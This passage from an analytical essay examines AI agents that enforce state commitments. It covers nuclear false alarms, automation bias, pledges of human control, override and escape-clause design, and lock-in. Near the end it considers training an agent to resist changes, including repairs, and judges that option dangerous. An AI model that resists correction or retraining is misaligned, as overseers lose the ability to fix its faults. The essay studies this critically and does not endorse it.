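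Engineers can learn from a false alarm and add a check, whereas in the Cuban crisis Kennedy had to see that a correctly triggered response was a mistake. The political scientist Scott Sagan doubts that organisations learn well even from false alarms. He argues that defence officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes instead of a warning system whose design made such failures normal. Before the alarms of June 1980, NORAD could not see what its own computers were sending to the other command posts.

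People also caused some of the alarms. Norwegian scientists gave the warning asked of them, but Russian officials failed to pass it on. NORAD's staff set off the alarm of 6 June 1980 by running equipment they knew to be suspect. Keeping people in the system means accepting errors like these along with people's ability to correct false alarms.

Human supervisors may also become less sceptical as machines become more impressive. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated recommendation over other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computerised aid, and the researchers told them that the gauges were fully reliable but the aid was not. When the aid failed to flag a problem, students who had it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it.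 When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

If a supervisor approved 65% of false alarms in the earlier example, their approval would raise the chance that an alarm was real from 0.1% to only about 0.15%. Trained officers facing a nuclear decision may behave differently from students in a simulator, and Petrov did distrust his satellites. But Podvig asks what would have happened in June 1980 if a sophisticated AI assessment had appeared in place of the random numbers. An officer who called NORAD for help might have found that nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion.

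In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn report an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it, while those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to trust it too much. The bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Training could therefore help, though it could also make officers too sceptical of warnings. Brown worried in 1980 that repeated false alarms would lead officers to ignore a real one.

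A government whose officials nearly always approve the machine's recommendation takes on most of the machine's errors but adds little credibility to its threat, because a rival cannot inspect the officials' habits.

### Why the record is kinder to agents that refuse

False alarms can outnumber real ones when the real event is rare, but this matters much less for an agent that can only refuse orders. Suppose one order in a thousand would breach the state's promise, and the agent blocks that order along with 5% of the lawful ones. It then makes about 50 mistaken refusals for every correct one. An agent that retaliated with that error rate would be catastrophic. But if a breach would do 1,000 times as much harm as the delay from a mistaken refusal, the refusing agent is easily worth having.

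The false alarms even support one kind of precommitted restraint. Wright's remedy for them is to remove the option of launching missiles before an attack has landed. In 2015, he calculated that losing every land-based missile would still leave the United States with more than 1,000 warheads on submarines, so he thought the option added little to deterrence. An agent could enforce such a policy by refusing to transmit a launch order until it had confirmed nuclear explosions. This would have made all four alarms far less dangerous, whoever was on duty, and protected against Brzezinski's mistake as well as the chip's failure. A reliable lock on B-59's torpedo would have offered similar protection.

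Such a refusal is also risky, because a real attack might destroy the sensors the agent needs to confirm it. The agent would then block a retaliation that the state had a right to order, and a rival that knew this could strike the sensors first. Submarine crews would need another way to receive a valid order, and every alternative would weaken the lock.

The Cuban missile crisis is the harder case for agents built to refuse certain actions, because no list of forbidden actions would have covered every event of that day. Still, a mistaken refusal would have left Kennedy free to negotiate.

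### Pledges of human control

Several governments have promised to keep people in nuclear decisions. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made a similar statement to that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, China's first public commitment of this kind. Russia has made no comparable pledge.

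The American, British and French pledges cover the information that leaders receive as well as the decision itself, while the Chinese and American statement of 2024 mentions only the decision. None of the governments has offered a way to verify its promise, so by the standard of this argument the pledges are ordinary statements of intent. They also do not show how much a human in the loop contributes. In June 1980 people were involved at every step, and Podvig concludes that their presence guaranteed very little.

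The wording on human control is an awkward fit for agents that refuse orders. A system that blocked a president's order to launch on warning would keep a machine from starting a war, but it would also take some control away from the president. A government that wanted such a system would have to define human control as people always being able to prevent a launch, rather than one person always being able to order one.

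Votes at the United Nations have shown similar differences. In December 2024, only Russia and North Korea voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI in general. In late 2025, more than a hundred states supported a resolution specifically on AI in nuclear command and control, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The American vote did not cancel the American pledge, but it suggests that the United States would rather word its own promises than accept rules written by others.

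The most recent diplomatic opening is between the United States and China. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next exchange is due by November. By 7 October, neither government had announced any results, on nuclear weapons or anything else. Russia, which may still operate Perimeter, is not part of the talks.

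## Exit, override and accidental lock-in

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy could set aside a plan that he and his advisers had agreed on four days earlier. A state that hands a decision to a precommitted agent gives up that ability. Whether it gains by doing so depends partly on how often the agent faces a situation its makers did not foresee.

Suppose that, compared with leaving the decision to officials, a commitment gains the state G in each ordinary case and loses it L in each unforeseen one, and that a share q of cases are unforeseen. The commitment is better on average if (1 − q)G is greater than qL, so q has to be below G/(G + L). If G is 1 and L is 100, q has to be below 1/101, or about 1%.

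An override reduces L, because people can step in when the agent does something its makers did not intend. It also reduces G, because the rival expects the state to use the override whenever keeping its word becomes inconvenient. Suppose the override cuts L from 100 to 10 and G from 1 to 0.4. The table shows the state's average gain per case compared with discretion.

| Share of unforeseen cases | Agent without an override | Agent with an override |
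|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 1% | −0.01 | 0.30 |
| 2% | −1.02 | 0.19 |
| 5% | −4.05 | −0.12 |

The agent without an override does best when q is below about 0.7%. The override is worth having when q is between about 0.7% and 3.8%. Above that, the state should leave the decision to officials.

Nobody can measure q in advance, since it covers cases nobody thought of, and this uncertainty favours the override. If the makers think q is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3%, the agent without an override loses 0.57 on average and the agent with one gains 0.24. These figures assume that somebody notices the mistake in time to use the override. If the agent launches missiles within minutes, an override that officials need an hour to use reduces G without changing L.

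### Leaving some choices open

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies this trade-off in people who save too little. It models someone who expects to be tempted to overspend but also to learn something useful, such as how badly they will need the money. Removing every future choice would prevent the overspending, but the person could no longer act on what they learn. The trade-off exists only because outsiders cannot verify what the person learns. If they could, a contract could depend on it.

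Amador and colleagues found that the best arrangement always holds some people to a minimum level of saving and often leaves them free to save as they like above that. They applied the result to constitutions that limit public spending. In that version, the government learns how much citizens need public services but always wants to spend more on them than citizens would. If needs vary in a certain way, the best constitution is a simple spending cap. Refusing the very largest requests involves no trade-off, because no level of need would justify spending that much.

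Suppose the need for services is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If the government values services 25% more than citizens do, the best cap binds in the third of cases where the need is greatest. If it values them twice as much, the best cap binds in two thirds of cases.

An agent that refuses a few drastic actions and leaves everything else to officials works much like a spending cap. In an extreme case, the cap holds the government to a moderate choice, whereas a retaliating agent forces an extreme one on it.

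A cap can also have an escape clause for real emergencies. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) adds an audit that reveals whether the government's claimed need is genuine. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule lets the government act freely up to the cap and requires it to pass an audit to exceed it. The audits also stop governments with modest needs from pretending to have great ones. If audits are more expensive, it can be better to audit only middling claims, but whoever sets the rule must then be able to stick to decisions that look wasteful afterwards.

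Germany has tightened the escape clause in its fiscal rule. Until 2010, the government could exceed its borrowing limit during a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". The newer clause covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and parliament must approve both its use and a plan to repay the excess borrowing. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes the same structure in world trade rules, where governments set tariffs freely below a negotiated cap and need verification to go above it.

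An escape clause is especially useful when the parties cannot write enough rules in advance. *Contracting with Endogenously Incomplete Commitment* finds that such clauses are valuable when there are fewer contracts than types of people they must suit. Similarly, any policy for international crises has fewer rules than situations it must cover. However, someone has to verify that there is an emergency, and neither the state nor its rival is neutral. A panel of judges could do this in a tariff dispute that lasts for months, but would be too slow during a missile alarm.

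### Exits that keep most of the commitment

The simplest exit is an expiry date. q tends to rise over time as circumstances drift away from what the makers had in mind. Suppose the agent handles one case a year, G is 1, L is 100, and q starts at 0.2% and rises by 0.2 percentage points a year. Without an override, the state gains about 2 over the first four years, breaks even in the fifth and loses more every year after that. Over thirty years it loses about 64. An expiry date after four years captures nearly all of the benefit.

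If a commitment expires on a fixed date, the state can wait until then and attack, as it can when an escrow returns its deposit on a fixed date. A rival may also attack first as the date approaches. A rolling term avoids this. If the state renews a five-year commitment every year, the rival always has at least four years of protection left, and a decision not to renew serves as a warning.

A notice period requires the state to announce its exit and then wait before leaving. The wait should be at least as long as the rival needs to rebuild the defences it gave up. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003, it announced that it would leave the next day, saying it had already served the rest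 of the three months. An agent could restart the full notice period after every suspension.

Notice periods suit promises of restraint better than threats, because a state that gives notice that it is ending a threat tells its rival when an attack will be safe. Notice also doesn't help against a misfire, which is over long before the period ends.

Under a delayed override, officials can stop the agent, but their order takes effect only after a fixed time. A rival then gains little by frightening leaders during a crisis, because their order would take effect too late to help it. Suppose the delay is three days. If the agent punishes within an hour of the trigger, officials cannot prevent a mistaken punishment. If it waits a week, they always have time to cancel, so the threat is no more credible than one they made themselves. The delay is useful mainly for punishments that continue, such as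 a cut in gas exports. Officials could end a mistaken cut after three days, but a guilty rival would still lose at least three days of gas.

Alternatively, each side could hold a key, so that the policy changes only if both agree. This suits a promise of restraint. When the agent blocks something harmless, the rival has little reason to withhold its key, although it might demand something in return. If the mistaken refusal leaves the state worse off by 50, the rival can demand concessions worth almost that much.

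A two-key override, which stops the agent only if both states agree, doesn't work for threats. As Schelling pointed out, neither side benefits from the punishment once deterrence has failed. Both would turn their keys after a real attack as readily as after a false alarm, so a rival that foresaw this would not be deterred.

### Exit at a fixed price

Trade agreements often include an escape clause, which *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) defines as a provision that lets a country suspend concessions it has made without violating the agreement. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization's rules, a government that used the clause had to negotiate compensation with the exporters it harmed or face equivalent retaliation. It then resumed compliance with its reputation intact. Other countries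 tolerated the temporary suspension because they might need the clause themselves.

The penalty for using an escape clause has to be high enough to deter routine use, but low enough that a government under severe pressure uses the clause instead of abandoning the agreement. Suppose a government would gain 2 by breaking the rules in an ordinary year and 12 in a year of severe pressure at home, and that abandoning the agreement would lose it 8 in future cooperation. With a penalty of 1, it uses the clause every year and the agreement barely constrains it. With a penalty of 10, it abandons the agreement in a bad year, because that gives a net gain of 4 instead of 2. With a penalty of 5, it keeps to the rules in ordinary years and uses the clause in bad ones. Any penalty between 2 and 8 has this effect.

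Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. Governments bargain hard over terms that will bind them for decades, but less hard if they can occasionally depart from those terms. Escape clauses may therefore help persuade leaders who, as Reiter argues, dislike tying their hands.

They note that some arms control agreements, such as the SALT treaties on strategic weapons, have no such clause. This may be partly because a government can reverse a tariff the following year, while a state that pays to exit its promise not to strike first can't return to cooperation afterwards. A priced exit makes more sense for promises about exports, patrols or missile tests. The price also has to rise with the gains from breaking the promise, which is the power shift problem again.

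A state whose voters would never accept paying a rival could instead agree to scrap some of its own equipment each time it used the exit. *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrected two results in Amador and colleagues' paper and showed that the best contract can include deliberate waste, which economists call money burning.

### The wording of NATO's Article 5

Some commitments are worded to leave a good deal of discretion. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 treats an armed attack on one ally in Europe or North America as an attack on all of them, but it obliges each ally to take "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". An ally could arguably meet this obligation by sending supplies. The drafters chose this wording partly because American senators wanted Congress to keep its power to decide on war.

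*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that agents could strengthen compliance with treaty commitments, including mutual defence. An agent that enforced NATO's Article 5 would have to establish what action its government deemed necessary. If it asked the government, the commitment would be no firmer than before. If its makers settled the answer in advance, the agent would remove the flexibility that helped to get the treaty signed.

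### The Iran snapback

Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. When world powers agreed in 2015 to lift the Council's sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme, they needed a way to restore them that neither Russia nor China could block. Their solution, known as the snapback, made the return of sanctions the default. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, the old sanctions return 30 days after a participant complains of "significant non-performance" unless the Council votes before then to continue the relief. Because the sanctions return without a vote, a veto can only block continued relief.

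France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the mechanism in August 2025. On 19 September the Council failed to pass a resolution that would have kept the relief in place, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

The resolution that contained the mechanism was due to expire on 18 October, so the three governments had to start the process by mid-September or lose the option. An expiry date limits how long a threat can last, but it also gives a state a reason to carry out the threat before that date.

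The legal trigger worked despite objections from Russia and China, two permanent members of the Security Council, but both deny that it did. Russia argues that the United States gave up its rights by leaving the deal in 2018, and that the three European governments forfeited theirs through their own violations. Russia and China also say the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025. The committee meant to oversee them has no chair and cannot work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026). Diplomats said the two countries had also rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts.

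On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the Iran sanctions panel's mandate, though the extension had 11 votes in favour. Britain insisted that the sanctions still bind every UN member. France is looking for other ways to enforce them, and one possibility is a monitoring team outside the Council like the one that replaced the North Korea panel, according to The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

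The designers of the snapback protected the trigger from a veto but left enforcement to governments and committees that could refuse to act. An agent that controlled the sanctions directly, for example by freezing accounts, would partly solve this problem, but only for accounts its own state could reach.

The threat had also failed to keep Iran within the deal's limits. By the time the sanctions returned, Iran had accumulated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, and Israel and the United States had already bombed its nuclear sites. The snapback threat had weakened years earlier, when the United States restored its own sanctions and Iran lost much of the relief the deal had promised.

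The snapback also made the sanctions much harder to end than to restore. Lifting them again would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. A state that designs an automatic punishment should decide in advance what will end it.

### Commitments that outlive their purpose

A commitment can persist after everyone involved would prefer to end it, sometimes because of a drafting error. The 2015 UN Security Council resolution on the Iran nuclear deal named the participants but did not say what would happen if one left. In August 2020, two years after leaving, the United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Most Council members rejected this, and the sanctions stayed lifted. An agent that followed the list literally would have restored them.

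Circumstances can also change. Suppose a state installs an agent that cuts off gas exports if a rival's troops cross a certain border. Ten years later the two countries are allies, and the troops cross because the government on the other side has invited them to help after an earthquake. The crossing still meets the trigger, so the agent cuts off the gas.

International law has a narrow remedy for such cases. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can sometimes end a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Courts rarely accept this argument. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected it when Hungary tried to leave a treaty on building dams on the Danube. A precommitted agent would need its own version of this rule, but a generous version would give the state an easy excuse to back out.

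A state can also lose the knowledge it needs to change the agent safely. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the United States had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a classified material used in a nuclear warhead. The manufacturers had kept few records in the 1980s, and nearly all the experts had since left or retired. A similar loss is more likely with an agent that nobody is allowed to modify, because engineers would get no practice. After twenty years, they might understand its software too poorly to predict what a repair would do.

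The government with the power to override an agent may cease to exist. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, six years after Perimeter went on duty. Russia took over the system, and the officers in its bunkers could take orders from the new government. If Perimeter had been a fully automatic agent that accepted changes only from the Soviet leadership, nobody would have had the authority to change it. The Soviet Union also left nuclear missiles in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, so such an agent might have continued to defend a state that no longer existed, using weapons based in several new ones.

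Even a government with the keys and engineers to repair its agent may be afraid to, since a rival can mistake a repair for preparation to attack. The mechanism that degrades a state's own assets after a first strike could make this worse. Patell and Guest consider extending its trigger to any attempt to build AI systems without the mechanism, so that the state could not escape it by replacing the agent. A government that tried to replace a faulty agent with a safer design could then trigger the damage to its own assets.

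The longest-lasting lock-in would come from agents that pass their policies on to their successors, which some people might want as a safeguard for a promise of restraint. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued that human-level AI could make it technically feasible to preserve detailed goals almost perfectly and to run institutions that would pursue them for millions of years. Digital systems can keep exact copies of their goals and check their behaviour against them, which could limit the drift that occurs in human institutions as people die, forget and reinterpret their instructions.

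Their argument concerns systems that nobody has built yet, and today's models hold to their policies far less reliably than those systems would. A state's agent also doesn't need to last for millennia to do harm. The agent in the earlier example was leaving the state worse off by the sixth year.

### Correcting an agent that is meant to be permanent

Developers need to be able to correct a faulty AI system, but the rival wants assurance that nobody can change it. If the state retrains its agent, the rival may not be able to tell whether the state is fixing a fault or breaking its promise.

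One compromise is a year-long trial in which the agent would watch real events and record what it would have done, without controlling anything, and the state could correct it freely. The state would then lock the agent while the rival's inspectors watched. The trial would catch common faults but few rare ones. A fault that occurs on average once in twenty years has about a 5% chance of appearing during the trial, and the unforeseen cases that matter most are probably at least that rare.

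Once the agent is locked, the state could submit each correction to the rival before installing it. The rival's engineers could read a new line in a short program in an afternoon, but further training can slightly change billions of weights, so the rival would have to test the whole agent again. During that testing, the state would have to either leave a known fault in place or switch the agent off.

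A government can switch off a refusing agent for repair without breaking a promise. Switching off a retaliating agent suspends the threat until the repair is finished, and the rival would know exactly when the threat was suspended. A government might therefore hide a known fault in a retaliating agent rather than repair it.

Training the agent to resist changes would reassure the rival most, but it would also be the most dangerous option, because the agent would resist repairs as firmly as tampering. Putting the lock outside the agent is safer, for example in hardware that both states guard and can open together. The agent would then have no reason to oppose correction. Like the two keys, though, this arrangement suits promises better than threats.

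### Who may bind later governments

An agent that outlasts the government that installed it binds people who had no say in the decision. Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to bind later ones. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, he used mortality tables to calculate that constitutions and laws should lapse after 19 years. Madison replied that some burdens, such as debts from a war of independence, also benefit later generations. He also feared that if every law expired, people would respect the government less and fight over the laws each time they lapsed.

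Madison's first point is the best argument for entrenching a promise of restraint. If a promise prevents a war, later citizens benefit as much as present ones. The promise can't do this if every new government may drop it, which is the type shift problem. States already accept some entrenchment. Treaties bind later governments, and Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish its basic principles, including the protection of human dignity.

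The work on fiscal constitutions supports entrenchment on the further condition that the people who write the rule want what is best for citizens. In Amador and colleagues' model they do, and the government they restrain is biased. A government that installs an agent may have that bias itself. In the example where q rises each year, a government in office for five years gains about 2 from an agent with no expiry date, and its successors lose about 66 over the next 25 years. A government that counted only its own term would install the agent.

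Patell and Guest warn that if a country can make reliable commitments about its AI, adversaries may find it easier to coerce it into making them. A frightened government could make a concession that its successors would have refused, with no way to undo it once the danger had passed. Patell and Guest suggest developing mechanisms suited only to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty, but it is hard to see how a mechanism could distinguish these from unreasonable ones.

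Ordinary laws bind later governments more loosely. The American War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to end hostilities within 60 days if Congress has not approved them. In 2011, the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya did not count as hostilities. In 2018, the government argued that its strikes on Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. An agent with a fixed definition would have closed such loopholes, but it would also have prevented a later government from reinterpreting a rule that had become absurd.

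Constitutions are hard to change, but most include a procedure that lets citizens amend them. An agent's policy could include one too. A legislature could activate the agent with the majority it needs to ratify a treaty, and a larger majority could end the commitment after a notice period the rival state had accepted. This arrangement is easier to justify for promises of restraint than for threats, which can commit later citizens to a war.

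Tying the expiry date to elections would respect later voters more, but a commitment that ends on the day a new government takes office gives the rival no assurance about that government. Letting the commitment run for two more years would give the rival time to see what the new leaders are like, and the leaders time to decide whether to renew it.
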